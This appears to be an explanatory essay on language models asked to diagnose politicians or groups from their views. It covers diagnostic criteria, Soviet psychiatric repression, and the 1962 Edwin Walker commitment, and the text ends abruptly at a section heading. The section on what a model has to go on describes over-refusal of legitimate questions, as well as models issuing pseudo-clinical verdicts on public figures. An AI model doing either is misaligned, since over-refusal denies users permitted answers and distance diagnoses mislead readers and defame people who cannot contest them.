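# Language models and requests to diagnose people or groups from their political views

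## What is being asked, and what a diagnosis requires

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to diagnose other people from their politics. Some of these requests concern public figures, some concern whole movements, and some concern a relative or a stranger online. Diagnosis at a distance means assigning a mental disorder to someone the speaker has not examined, from public statements, footage or reports. Pathologizing is the broader habit of treating a belief or a group as a symptom of illness, and not as a position to be argued with. Three prompts show the range:

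- "Does Senator X have narcissistic personality disorder? Just look at how he talks about himself."
- "Explain why liberals are mentally ill."
- "Here are thirty of my brother-in-law's posts about the election. What's wrong with him?"

The second prompt could just as easily be about "conservatives", and a sound method of answering it must give the same answer for both groups.

### The claims inside the question

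Somebody who says of the senator that "he interrupted the moderator eleven times and called himself the greatest legislator in history" is describing behaviour, and anyone can check the description against a recording. Somebody who says "he's narcissistic" is attributing a trait to him, a lasting tendency that people have in different degrees. *When Do Narcissists Burn Out?*, a study of surgeons, treats narcissism as a continuum on which every personality falls somewhere, and acknowledges that it is very hard to set a cut-off between the ordinary and the pathological.

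"He has narcissistic personality disorder" is a claim about a medical category. The American diagnostic manual, as summarized in *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?*, requires at least five of nine criteria, including a grandiose sense of self-importance, fantasies of unlimited success, a need for excessive admiration, entitlement and a lack of empathy. That review also warns against using "pathological narcissism" and the disorder's name interchangeably. The criteria are harder to judge during an election campaign, because a candidate's job is to seek admiration and tell crowds that nobody else can do the work. Almost any skilled campaigner will behave at a rally in ways that resemble several of the criteria.

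Unfitness for office is also distinct from mental disorder. A person with a well-managed disorder may govern competently, and corruption, laziness or ignorance can make someone unfit without any disorder. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, a president can be declared unable to discharge the duties of the office without a diagnosis. Finally, some people use clinical words as insults, calling someone "psycho", "delusional" or "a textbook narcissist" when they mostly mean "I can't stand him".

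A conversation can easily move from the recording to the verdict with no new evidence at any step. A model answering the senator prompt has to decide which of these claims it is dealing with, and the user often hasn't decided.

### What a diagnosis requires

American clinicians diagnose from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The World Health Organization's counterpart is the ICD, now in its eleventh revision. Both give criteria for each disorder, but meeting them is only part of a diagnosis. The DSM's general definition of a mental disorder also requires a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the underlying processes. Disorders usually bring significant distress or disability. An expectable response to a common stress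 or loss is not a disorder, so most people who sleep badly after their side loses an election would not have one on that basis.

A diagnosis also requires a minimum duration and the exclusion of other explanations. The ICD-11 entry for delusional disorder, reproduced by the French medical catalogue CISMeF under *ICD-11 code : 6A24*, requires delusions that last at least three months and occur outside any depressive, manic or mixed episode, without other characteristic symptoms of schizophrenia such as persistently hearing voices. For personality disorders, ICD-11 requires a pattern that appears across a range of personal and social situations, and it excludes patterns explained mainly by social or cultural factors, including political conflict. A senator's public appearances cover only one kind of situation, and most of them involve political conflict.

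A diagnosis also requires an examination. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition* recommend that a first evaluation review mood, anxiety, the content and flow of thought, perception and cognition, as well as past trauma and treatment. The guidelines also cover substance use, cultural factors and medical health. According to *Analysis on mental-insanity and cessation-of-dangerousness examinations in three Brazilian custodial institutions*, a complete examination usually also includes interviews with relatives or others who know the person, a physical examination, and laboratory tests or brain imaging. An overactive thyroid, for example, can make someone agitated and irritable, and it can't be detected from their speeches.

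### The clause on political deviance

One sentence of the DSM definition, which bears directly on political prompts, excludes "socially deviant behavior (e.g., political, religious, or sexual)" and conflicts mainly between a person and society, "unless the deviance or conflict results from a dysfunction in the individual". *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the manual's six successive definitions, all of which contain some version of this exclusion. Under the 1980 definition, social deviance "may or may not be commendable" but is not by itself a disorder. The 1987 revision added the words "political, religious, or sexual". Later commentators think the original definition's purposes included removing homosexuality from the list of disorders and answering psychiatry's critics.

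The exception is needed because people with extreme views can also be ill, and sometimes the illness drives the views. But the definition never explains what a dysfunction is. The psychiatrist Alfonso Troisi, whose critique Vacca and colleagues report, called it tautological: a disorder reflects a dysfunction, and the dysfunction is what defines the disorder. It is easy to apply the same circular reasoning to politics by treating an opinion as proof of a dysfunction, then citing that dysfunction to call the opinion a symptom. Soviet psychiatrists who diagnosed dissidents reasoned this way.

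Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder requires both the failure of an internal mechanism to do what natural selection shaped it to do and harm to the person, as judged by their society. The DSM has since made harm less central to its definition of disorder. The definition in the fourth edition included distress, disability or a raised risk of them, but since 2013 it has described disorders as only "usually associated" with them. Amoretti and Lalumera argued in 2019 for leaving harm out of the general definition, though they allowed that it might serve as a criterion for particular disorders. Biturajac and Jurjako argued in 2022 for keeping it in, partly because it protects people who merely depart from social norms.

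Whichever side of that dispute is right, the clause protects people only if the evidence of dysfunction comes from something other than their opinions. Hallucinations, incoherent speech or a sudden inability to hold a job would count as evidence, but wanting to abolish the police or the income tax would not. Under a similar rule in the Australian Capital Territory's Mental Health Act 2015, which *Mental health acts and out-of-hospital care* reproduces, nobody legally has a mental disorder or illness "only because" they express, or refuse to express, a particular political opinion. The word "only" still allows a diagnosis based on other evidence.

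### Delusion and unpopular belief

"Delusional" has a much narrower meaning in a clinic than in a political argument. The DSM-5 definition, which *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* gives in full, describes a false belief that is based on a faulty inference about the outside world and firmly held despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The belief does not count if other members of the person's "culture or subculture" ordinarily accept it. A value judgment counts only if it is "so extreme as to defy credibility", which excludes much political speech. "Taxation is theft" and "borders are immoral", for example, are value judgments that many people find credible.

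Falsity alone is a poor test of whether a belief is a delusion. In *Beliefs About Delusions*, Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2003) point out that psychiatrists often have to judge claims about an unfaithful spouse or a plot at work with no means of investigating them, and that they seldom put much effort into checking. Oddness is little better as a test. In a 1998 British survey that Bell and colleagues cite, 41 per cent of respondents believed in communication with the dead. Several studies have also found that psychiatrists agree poorly on which beliefs count as bizarre.

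Martha Mitchell, whose husband John was attorney general under Richard Nixon, is the best-known example of a person misjudged because others didn't check her claims. She insisted that people in the White House were committing crimes, and her listeners thought she was delusional until the Watergate investigation proved her right. The psychologist Brendan Maher later used the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for a clinician's error of mistaking a true but improbable report for a symptom. This error is dangerous in politics because accusations against powerful people tend to sound improbable, and the accused have good reason to encourage the diagnosis.

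A true belief can also rest on delusional reasoning. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* describes someone who finds proof of secret surveillance in every trivial event of the day and who, by coincidence, really is under surveillance. The clinician needs to know how the person arrived at the belief and what would change their mind, and a transcript of the belief alone rarely contains either.

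A belief shared by a group is usually not a delusion. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a clinical reference from Johns Hopkins University, defines a delusion as a fixed, false and idiosyncratic belief, and gives belief in UFOs as an example that generally doesn't qualify because a group holds it. One reason "liberals are delusional" and "conservatives are delusional" both fail as clinical statements is that a view tens of millions of people hold and teach to one another is not idiosyncratic, whatever its other faults.

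American courts have had to apply the distinction to so-called sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has legal authority over them. Some maintain that gold fringe on a courtroom flag turns the court into an admiralty court. Parker (2014), in *Competence to Stand Trial Evaluations of Sovereign Citizens*, reviewed 1,081 evaluations of whether defendants in Indianapolis could understand their trials and found nine who held such beliefs. Six completed the interview. Parker diagnosed one with delusional disorder, one with recurrent depression and three with substance abuse disorders; one had no diagnosis. The court ruled only the defendant with delusional disorder incompetent. That defendant was also the first sovereign citizen Parker had evaluated, and the ethics board allowed no case summaries, so readers can't judge whether a later evaluation would have reached the same result. Nine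 cases from one evaluator's files are too few to establish a rate, but they show that beliefs which sound psychotic to a judge can come from a subculture, and that an evaluator can tell the difference through an interview. The judges in *U.S. v. James* reasoned similarly about tax protesters and other litigants with baseless legal theories, noting that airline pilots and dentists had held such views without anyone doubting their competence.

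Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* that the sharing test worked reasonably well until people with very eccentric ideas could find one another online. Some forensic psychiatrists now use the term "extreme overvalued beliefs" for rigid, emotionally charged convictions that a person shares with a group and that come to dominate their life. Critics find the term too broad, and some say assessors can apply it only after a crime.

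Even psychiatrists who examine a person directly can disagree about the diagnosis. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and two pairs of psychiatrists examined him. According to Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli's *Delusions and Responsibility for Action* (2013), Torgeir Husby and Synne Sørheim diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, citing among other things Breivik's claim to lead a Knights Templar organisation that, according to the police, did not exist. Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen then rejected that diagnosis in favour of a narcissistic personality disorder with pathological lying. Some observers thought the first pair had overlooked how common such talk was in far-right circles. The psychiatrist Ingrid Melle thought it more likely that he had schizophrenia throughout and that his symptoms had faded by the second round of interviews. Bortolotti and colleagues also point out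 that one can call Breivik's racist beliefs badly supported, closed to counter-evidence and dangerous without first deciding whether any of them was a delusion.

### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a neural network that its developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give answers that people or automated graders rate well. It generates a reply one piece at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the reply so far. The training text includes the nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and many articles and posts that apply them to politicians. A model can therefore easily generate a fluent case for the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

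The model has only the material that the user supplies or that it can look up. Many models can search the web, but a search on the senator returns more reporting and opinion. The model cannot interview him, order a blood test or ask his family what he is like at home. It has even less on the brother-in-law, just thirty posts chosen by the person who thinks something is wrong with him. However well models infer traits from writing, a trait score cannot replace the missing history.

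If a model complies anyway and says that a politician meets seven of nine diagnostic criteria, its reply reads like a clinical finding, and the user can post it as one. This makes a political attack look like a medical judgment and shifts discussion away from the politician's actual conduct. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule forbids its members to give such professional opinions on public figures without an examination and authorization, but the rule doesn't apply to software.

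A model that refuses every request mixing politics with mental health will decline some that it could have answered without harm, which is usually called over-refusal. A voter may want to know what a candidate's published medical report means, whether Woodrow Wilson could still govern after his stroke in 1919, or what researchers have found about depression and party allegiance. The public record has answers to all of these questions. Suppose the user with the thirty posts adds that the brother-in-law hasn't slept for four nights and says the neighbours have bugged his walls. The model should then set his politics aside and tell the user that several nights without sleep, together with a new fear of this kind, call for prompt medical attention, and that somebody should also find out whether the neighbours have done anything.

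## Psychiatry used against dissent: the Soviet case and its parallels

Between about 1960 and the late 1980s, Soviet courts and police sent people to psychiatric hospitals for handing out leaflets, writing open letters, practising a religion or trying to emigrate. Tsar Nicholas I had declared the philosopher Pyotr Chaadayev insane in 1836, but Soviet officials had a theory, a diagnostic category in textbooks and a national institute to support them. KGB papers, smuggled diaries and later re-examinations of the patients show how psychiatrists came to diagnose opinions as illness.

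### How an opinion became a symptom

In a speech that *Pravda* printed in May 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev acknowledged that some people under communism might still be mentally ill. He said of those who might call for opposition to communism on this basis that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal". Robert van Voren (2011) quotes the speech in *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* to illustrate a common belief among officials and doctors that nobody could have a logical reason to oppose what they saw as the best system in the world. Van Voren, a scholar of the Soviet Union, campaigned for decades against the use of psychiatry to repress dissidents.

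The diagnosis came from Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years. He and his Moscow colleagues held that schizophrenia was far more common than others supposed, because it could begin with mild symptoms and progress only later. They called one slow form "sluggish schizophrenia". A patient could have it without hallucinations or other psychotic symptoms, while keeping a job and a social life. Some patients supposedly overrated their own importance and had grandiose ideas about reforming society, so psychiatrists listed "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among the symptoms.

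The diagnosis was almost impossible to disprove, because the theory predicted that a patient would seem well. Marat Vartanyan, one of the profession's leading officials, told a Soviet newspaper in 1987 that such a person was healthy, and perhaps cleverer than his listener, until somebody mentioned his favourite topic. His colleague Andrei Mukhin said that hospitals held these patients because they spread "pathological reformist ideas among the masses". A few months later the same newspaper found "an exceptional interest in philosophical systems, religion and art" among the symptoms in a 1985 manual from Snezhnevsky's school, and concluded that any sane person could receive the diagnosis. Unlike the American manual's clause on political deviance, Snezhnevsky's category required no evidence of a dysfunction apart from the patient's opinions.

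*"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* traces Moscow research on "mild" schizophrenia to 1924, before the concept was used politically. Western psychiatrists narrowed their concept of schizophrenia during the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, while Snezhnevsky's school kept a broad one. In a 1973 World Health Organization study, a computer program reclassified schizophrenia cases from several countries and moved Moscow's cases into non-psychotic categories far more often than the other cases. Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran read 64 articles on schizophrenia from the main Soviet psychiatric journal, published in 1978 and 1983, and judged that elsewhere many of the patients would have been diagnosed with depression, anxiety or personality disorder.

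### From arrest to hospital

Two articles of the Russian republic's criminal code covered most political speech. Article 70 punished "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", and Article 190-1 punished slander of the Soviet state. *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, a 1990 report by Human Rights Watch's Helsinki Watch division, describes the usual procedure after an arrest. The investigator ordered a psychiatric examination, generally at the Serbsky Institute for Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow. If the institute's commission found the defendant not responsible for his actions, a court held a perfunctory hearing without him and committed him indefinitely to a "special psychiatric hospital" run by the Ministry of Internal Affairs.

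Investigators could send someone for a compulsory examination only if they had enough evidence that the person had committed a "socially dangerous" act, so they had decided the question of guilt before any trial. The code did not require the defendant to attend the trial. American psychiatrists and lawyers who interviewed patients and former patients in 1989 found that all but one of those they asked had been tried in absentia, and none recalled being shown the experts' findings.

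Human Rights Watch thought the authorities preferred hospitals because prosecutors had no case to prove and staff could control behaviour with drugs. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* disagrees in part, arguing that repressive states tend to follow their own rules closely and that many of these cases took as much paperwork as an ordinary prosecution. Both accounts agree that the open-ended stay was useful to the authorities, though in practice it may not have been so open-ended. Anatoly Koryagin, a psychiatrist who examined 17 victims or likely victims and went to prison for this work, noticed that people accused of slander usually stayed about three years, and people accused of agitation seven or more. Those were the maximum sentences under the two articles. The sample is small and comes from a committed opponent of the system, but the length of an illness should not depend on the sentence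 for the alleged offence.

### How many people

Nobody has a full count of the people affected. F. V. Kondratiev, who worked at the Serbsky Institute, found that since 1961 investigators had sent its political department 309 people charged with agitation and another 61 charged with slander. These were referrals, and examiners may have found some of those people sane. He also conceded that prosecutors charged some political offenders with hooliganism and other ordinary crimes, and his figures leave those cases out.

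The International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, a campaign group in Amsterdam, built a different list from information that dissidents got out of the country. The list held more than a thousand names, with details such as date of birth, offence and hospital, and the group published 340 of them in a biographical dictionary in 1990. The KGB is a third source. In 1976 its officers told their East German counterparts that they had arrested 124 people for anti-Soviet propaganda or slander in 1973 and 89 in 1974, and that half of them, roughly a hundred people over the two years, were mentally ill.

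Van Voren concludes that the total number of people confined ran into the thousands. The figure depends on what he calls a "grey zone" of people whom local officials confined, usually for shorter periods, after a complaint or a quarrel. This group makes up the largest part of the estimate, but no list of them exists because the dissident movement never learned their names. Van Voren (2026) estimates in *In memoriam* that about a third of Soviet political prisoners were sent to psychiatric facilities.

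### Pyotr Grigorenko, ill and then sane and then ill

Major General Pyotr Grigorenko was a decorated veteran who headed a department at the Frunze Military Academy. He criticized the leadership at a party conference in 1961, lost his post, and began handing out leaflets calling for a return to Leninism. In April 1964 the Serbsky Institute diagnosed a "paranoid" development of the personality with early hardening of the arteries in the brain. Its evidence included "reformist ideas", an inflated view of himself and a refusal to be argued out of his opinions. He later recalled that a doctor there had asked what he could lack on 800 roubles a month. By his account, she was delighted to write down his reply that she wouldn't understand and that he "couldn't breathe".

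The hospital released him in 1965. He took up the cause of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported to Central Asia in 1944, and in May 1969 the police arrested him in Tashkent. Four psychiatrists examined him there that August, on KGB premises and with the investigator in the room. Their report, translated in the record of a 1972 U.S. Senate hearing, describes much of what the Serbsky doctors had seen: he was stubborn, tended to overrate his abilities, and went red and raised his voice when asked about the charges. The psychiatrists called these character traits. They wrote that his activity was purposeful, concerned concrete events, and arose from convictions that others shared. They found no mental illness, though they accepted that he might have had a passing illness in 1964. They advised against an in-patient examination because they thought it would only complicate the diagnosis.

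The investigators flew Grigorenko to Moscow for one anyway. On 19 November a commission under Georgy Morozov, the Serbsky's director, questioned him and declared him ill. *Grigorenko’s prison diary, February 1970* (2014), published in the online English edition of the underground human rights bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, gives his comparison of the two sessions. The Tashkent doctors spent about three hours with him, checked one another's physical findings and argued. The Moscow session took twenty minutes, and only the chairman and a man in a brown suit, the one person without a white coat, seem to have asked anything. Grigorenko admitted that his leaflets had been a mistake, and Morozov tried to get him to agree that psychiatric treatment had corrected it. Grigorenko replied that "not every mistake a man makes is the result of damage to his psyche". The Moscow commission had the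 same papers as the Tashkent doctors, plus one more brain-wave recording and one more set of psychological tests.

The timings come from Grigorenko, who had good reason to prefer the first commission. The Tashkent report does support him on one point, since it records his reflexes, pupils and blood pressure, as a real examination would. A Tashkent court could have settled the contradiction in February 1970, when the defence asked it to call Grigorenko and appoint a third commission. The presiding judge refused both requests, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970* (2014). Grigorenko spent the next three years in a special hospital near Kaliningrad.

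### Semyon Gluzman's report

In 1971 Semyon Gluzman, a Kyiv psychiatrist of about 25, studied the case documents and concluded, without examining General Grigorenko, that he was sane and that the state had confined him for political reasons. OSA Archivum's catalogue entry *Unofficial Expert Opinion about P.G. Grigorenko* (1972) attributes what is probably the same written opinion to three anonymous psychiatrists, who addressed it to the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the Moscow Human Rights Committee. In 1972 a court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labour camp and three in exile. Sakharov later wrote, in an appeal quoted in JTA's *Psychiatrists urge amnesty for exiled Soviet colleague*, that the opinion had played an important part in drawing the world's attention to the abuse. In 1991, four years after Grigorenko's death, a commission of psychiatrists from across the Soviet Union reversed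 the official diagnosis.

So Gluzman's report, the most admired document in this history, is a diagnosis of someone he hadn't examined. A rule against all such opinions would have prohibited his work along with Morozov's.

One can defend Gluzman without abandoning the rule, because he was checking a finding that others had already made. The papers on Grigorenko that had reached the West by 1972 contain a life history, hospital observations and the results of physical examinations. A trained reader can use them to judge whether the official conclusion follows from the recorded evidence. A psychiatrist who announced a new illness from speeches and press reports would have to guess at all that evidence. The consequences of error also differed, since a false diagnosis of illness kept Grigorenko among violent offenders for years. A language model could do something similar to Gluzman if a user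 gave it a published court report and asked whether the psychiatrist's reasoning held up. If the report cited only political opinions as symptoms, the model could point that out without offering its own diagnosis.

Some of the people the Soviet state called mad were mentally ill, as American doctors found when they met the patients.

### The American visit and the World Psychiatric Association

In 1977 the World Psychiatric Association, the international federation of national psychiatric societies, condemned the Soviet use of psychiatry against dissent. Soviet officials called the charges slander. The Soviet society resigned from the association in January 1983, when it would almost certainly have faced expulsion, according to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990). Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted a better human rights record and let in an American government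 delegation over the objections of the psychiatric leadership.

The American delegation chose which patients to see and named the four hospitals it would visit only a week before it arrived in February 1989. Soviet authorities released 17 of the 37 people it had asked for before or during the visit, which Human Rights Watch considered the plainest admission of abuse. The delegation interviewed 27 people, some of them still in hospital. Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of the 27 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*, the delegation's scientific director, Darrel Regier, testified that the recorded symptoms included "delusions of reformism" and "anti-Soviet thoughts".

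Fifteen of the 27 were still in hospital. The Americans found no mental disorder in at least five of them and severe psychotic disorders in nine. Most of the nine came from a list that the US State Department had pressed on the American Psychiatric Association without verifying the cases. A sympathetic observer who judged all fifteen sane from the political charges alone would have been wrong about most of them. The delegation nonetheless concluded that the state had detained most of the 27 for political reasons. The two findings are compatible, because a person who has schizophrenia can still be in hospital because of a leaflet.

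William Carpenter, who interviewed recently released patients that year, remembered a robust, assertive man in his fifties with a long history of trouble with the government. In Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive*, Carpenter recalls that an interviewer could have seen in him some grandiosity, or an elevated mood just short of mania, but also someone who might have made "a career as a charismatic political leader". Even face to face, an experienced psychiatrist could not easily tell whether such traits were symptoms or political talent.

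The WPA readmitted the Soviet society in Athens in October 1989, by 291 votes to 45 with 19 abstentions. It required an inspection within a year and, if the abuse continued, a special meeting to consider suspension. The Soviet delegation read out an acknowledgement that under "previous political conditions" abuse had "occurred", but it named no one responsible. Western doctors had negotiated the sentence with a Foreign Ministry official while the Soviet psychiatrists were out of the room. Within days, the health ministry's chief psychiatrist told a newspaper that there had been some cases of abuse but that it had not been systematic.

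### Whether the psychiatrists believed it

Some psychiatrists plainly knew that the diagnoses were political. In 1971 the director of a hospital in Tomsk told his staff to expect many patients between 4 and 7 November, around the anniversary of the Revolution, and to admit them all with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute said on Polish television in 2001 that when the KGB made requests, "we knew what they expected". In *Current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses*, Reddaway cites a psychiatrist who defended himself in 1989 by saying he had been following an order. Reddaway answers that many colleagues in the same position had quietly found ways to avoid taking part.

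Other evidence suggests that Soviet psychiatrists sincerely believed their diagnoses. In the mid-1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko joined a study that re-examined sixty former victims. She found the names of colleagues and friends under the original diagnoses, and as she compared the victims with their files, she realized that she could have written those diagnoses herself. Many Soviet psychiatrists couldn't understand why someone would give up a career and a family for an idea, and the diagnosis of "reform delusions" gave them an explanation. They also had few ways to learn otherwise, since the state kept most Western psychiatric literature in restricted library collections.

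Scholars still disagree about Snezhnevsky's role in the repression. Two psychiatrists from his own research centre wrote an unpublished study in the 1990s that described him as a gifted scientist who submitted to the authorities rather than the architect of the repression. *By any Other Name …* argues that he is unlikely to have built his model for political ends, and that in a state with independent courts and universities it would have been one of several classifications. However, he took part in some examinations of dissidents himself. The World Health Organization study supports the view that the category did not have a political origin, because it suggests that Moscow psychiatrists over-diagnosed schizophrenia in patients generally, but such an origin would not excuse the commission that overruled the Tashkent evaluation in twenty minutes.

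A language model trained not to lie could still make the honest mistake. If it had learned psychiatry from Soviet journals, it would have treated perseverance and plans for reform as symptoms and written fluent diagnoses with references. Semyon Gluzman later collected examples from that literature. One study listed "excessive religiosity" as an illness, and another recommended an ordinary hospital for schizophrenic reformers who talked but did little. Current models are also trained on refutations of this work, along with many posts that diagnose politicians. Korotenko recognized the error only after she interviewed the patients.

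Discredited ideas also persist in respectable sources. The Russian edition of the international disease classification moved sluggish schizophrenia under the heading of schizotypal disorder. In April 2021 the WPA congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his ninetieth birthday and praised his contribution to psychiatry. Van Voren (2021) pointed out in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* that Smulevich had been one of the main researchers on the diagnosis.

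### Slavery, civil rights, China and wartime Russia

A loosely defined diagnosis can serve prejudice in a democracy too. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed "drapetomania", a disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away. He assumed that Black people were naturally submissive, so he attributed their escapes to illness, and he recommended whipping as one way to prevent it. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted mocked the idea by noting that white indentured servants also ran away.

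In 1968 the psychiatrists Walter Bromberg and Franck Simon described a "protest psychosis" in Black American men, with hostility to white people and delusions that drew on Black nationalist ideas. Some of their patients may well have been psychotic, and delusions do reflect the politics of their time, but the name was a problem because it made protest part of the disease. In his 2010 book *The Protest Psychosis*, Jonathan Metzl studied the records of a Michigan state hospital and argued that schizophrenia there became a diagnosis of angry Black men during the 1960s. The federal government also used psychiatric power on the right when, in 1962, it committed Edwin Walker, a segregationist former general, for examination.

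China's Ministry of Public Security runs its own psychiatric hospitals, under the name Ankang, "peace and health". Robin Munro, a former director of Human Rights Watch's Hong Kong office, argued in 2000 that Chinese police had used forensic psychiatry against dissidents for decades, and later against the Falun Gong spiritual movement. He relied heavily on what Chinese psychiatrists had published about their own cases. The psychiatrists Alan Stone, Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman replied that he had not shown a system like the Soviet one, and that poor training and real illness could explain much of his evidence. The WPA's congress in Yokohama took up the matter in August 2002, and The Japan Times' *Psychiatric abuse in China* (2002) called the response lukewarm. Two years later the Chinese society of psychiatrists conceded that some of its members had mistaken spiritual beliefs for delusions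 and had misdiagnosed and mistreated people as a result, which it blamed on a lack of skill. As in the Soviet case, people disagreed about whether the doctors lied or believed their diagnoses, though the answer made little difference to the patients.

In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces, an offence that closely resembles the old Article 190-1. Police in St Petersburg arrested Viktoria Petrova that May over anti-war posts on social media. A court sent her for an in-patient examination, and in December 2023 it ordered compulsory treatment. Her lawyer said hospital staff had stripped her, tied her to a bed and injected her with drugs that left her barely able to speak. People abroad can't judge Petrova's health and don't need to. Helsinki Watch took the same position on 47 doubtful Soviet cases in 1990, writing that the issue was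 "not their sanity" but whether the laws behind the arrests were legitimate.

### The conditions that made it possible

Better diagnostic criteria would not have been enough to prevent the abuse. Carpenter thought that Soviet psychiatrists who were determined to diagnose dissenters could have done so without sluggish schizophrenia, using any manual, including the American one. But loose criteria made such diagnoses easier for the many psychiatrists who were not determined, because they could reach the expected diagnosis without noticing that they had distorted the criteria.

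The person who asked for the diagnosis usually wanted a particular result. In 1989 a district party secretary telephoned the police to say that Yury Sobolev was planning something nasty for an election meeting. A police official explained the situation by phone to a psychiatrist, who agreed to issue an admission order. At the trial that followed, a department chief at the hospital testified that he had given Sobolev a powerful injection because Sobolev refused to talk to him. Someone who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a political opponent cannot have the opponent committed, but also wants a particular answer.

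Patients had almost no way to correct a wrong diagnosis. Psychiatrists at local clinics had to accept diagnoses from higher institutions, so nobody below the Serbsky could overrule the ones it made. The periodic reviews required by law usually took less than ten minutes. A person whom a model labels in someone else's conversation has no chance to contest the label and will probably never learn of it.

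The label also let the authorities avoid answering what the person had said. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* observes that Soviet leaders gained by making dissidents and their causes look "crazy" and unworthy of the world's support. The clearest example may be Konstantin Päts, the former president of Estonia, whom the Soviet authorities held in psychiatric confinement after they annexed his country. His doctors recorded his constant claim to be the president of Estonia as a symptom.

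## Edwin Walker, Barry Goldwater and the rule against diagnosis at a distance

The American rule against diagnosis at a distance followed disputes over two men on the political right. The federal government committed Edwin Walker for a psychiatric examination in 1962, and a magazine declared Barry Goldwater mentally ill during his 1964 presidential campaign. Detailed court records of both cases show what evidence people had when they questioned each man's sanity.

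### The Walker commitment

Walker was a decorated major general who had resigned from the army in 1961 and begun giving anti-communist speeches. In September 1962 he called for protests in Mississippi, where Governor Ross Barnett was trying to keep James Meredith, a Black veteran, out of the all-white state university. A riot on 30 September left two people dead. Federal authorities arrested Walker the next day on charges that included insurrection and seditious conspiracy, and a commissioner set bail at $100,000. That night the director of federal prisons telegraphed orders to send him to the prison medical centre in Springfield, Missouri, saying that no other suitable place was available.

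On 2 October the US attorney asked a federal judge in Oxford, Mississippi, to have Walker's mental competence examined. He relied on a memorandum by Charles Smith, chief psychiatrist of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, who according to Walker's lawyers had never seen him. Smith had "carefully examined various news reports" of Walker's testimony to a Senate committee that April and of his appearances on campus. He thought they showed "seemingly bizarre outbursts" of a kind common in paranoid disorders. He also mentioned signs of psychosomatic and other disorders in Walker's medical history, and thought his behaviour "out of keeping with that of a person of his station". Judge Claude Clayton ordered the examination the same day, when Walker was already in Springfield. Walker's lawyers said there was no hearing.

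The news reports were poor evidence. The Associated Press reported that Walker led a charge of students against federal marshals, while United Press reported that he climbed a Confederate monument to urge the students to stop. A Texas jury later found the Associated Press version false, although the Supreme Court overturned Walker's libel award in 1967. Smith's remark about Walker's "station" was even weaker evidence. A former general who joins a segregationist protest departs from what people expect of generals, but such social deviance is not evidence of a dysfunction.

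In Smith's defence, he said only that the behaviour "may be" a sign of disturbance, and he was asking for an examination, which needs less evidence than a diagnosis. But his referral gave the government a medical reason to hold a political prisoner whose lawyers were trying to arrange bail. Walker stayed in the maximum-security building until 6 October. According to Realtime1960s' *Walker Released from Federal Prison*, a digest of period news, the court halved his bail after he agreed to an examination in Dallas.

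Robert Stubblefield, who headed the psychiatry department at Southwestern Medical School, carried out the examination. His report is in *Transcript of Record (Volume 3), Part 5*, part of the file from Walker's libel suit. Stubblefield interviewed Walker on three successive days in November and admitted him to a psychiatric ward. His staff tested Walker's blood and urine, X-rayed his skull, recorded his brain waves and gave him an intelligence test, on which he scored "superior". The physical examination showed slight deafness in one ear and an astigmatism. Stubblefield wrote that Walker understood the charges and could describe the events before his arrest without noticeable distortion.

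Stubblefield had deliberately addressed only whether Walker was competent to stand trial, which means understanding the case and being able to help his lawyers. Many people with a mental disorder meet that standard. Stubblefield explained that he had not tried to find out why Walker acted as he did. Andrew Watson, a University of Michigan psychiatrist who joined the last interview, made a similar point to the student newspaper, saying that the examiners "merely gave the data" and left the conclusion to the court (Pash, 1963, *Watson Cites Laws on Sanity*). Clayton found Walker competent, partly from watching him testify. A grand jury adjourned in January 1963, apparently without indicting Walker, and the government dropped the charges. Nobody established whether Smith's suspicion of a paranoid disorder was right.

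The choice of examiner was also political. Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent his career opposing involuntary treatment, advised Walker's lawyers and described the episode in *The Shame of Medicine* (2009), an essay for the libertarian foundation FEE. He says he told them to nominate a Dallas psychiatrist on a public salary who "could ill afford to declare Walker insane" over his racial views. Szasz's account is fiercely partisan, but this admission reflects badly on his own side, so it is probably reliable. He also recalls that the government's expert, Manfred Guttmacher, wanted to hold Walker for up to three months "for Mr. Walker's own good from a medical point of view". An examination provides far better evidence than newspaper reports, but the people who arrange it still have their own interests.

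### The Fact poll

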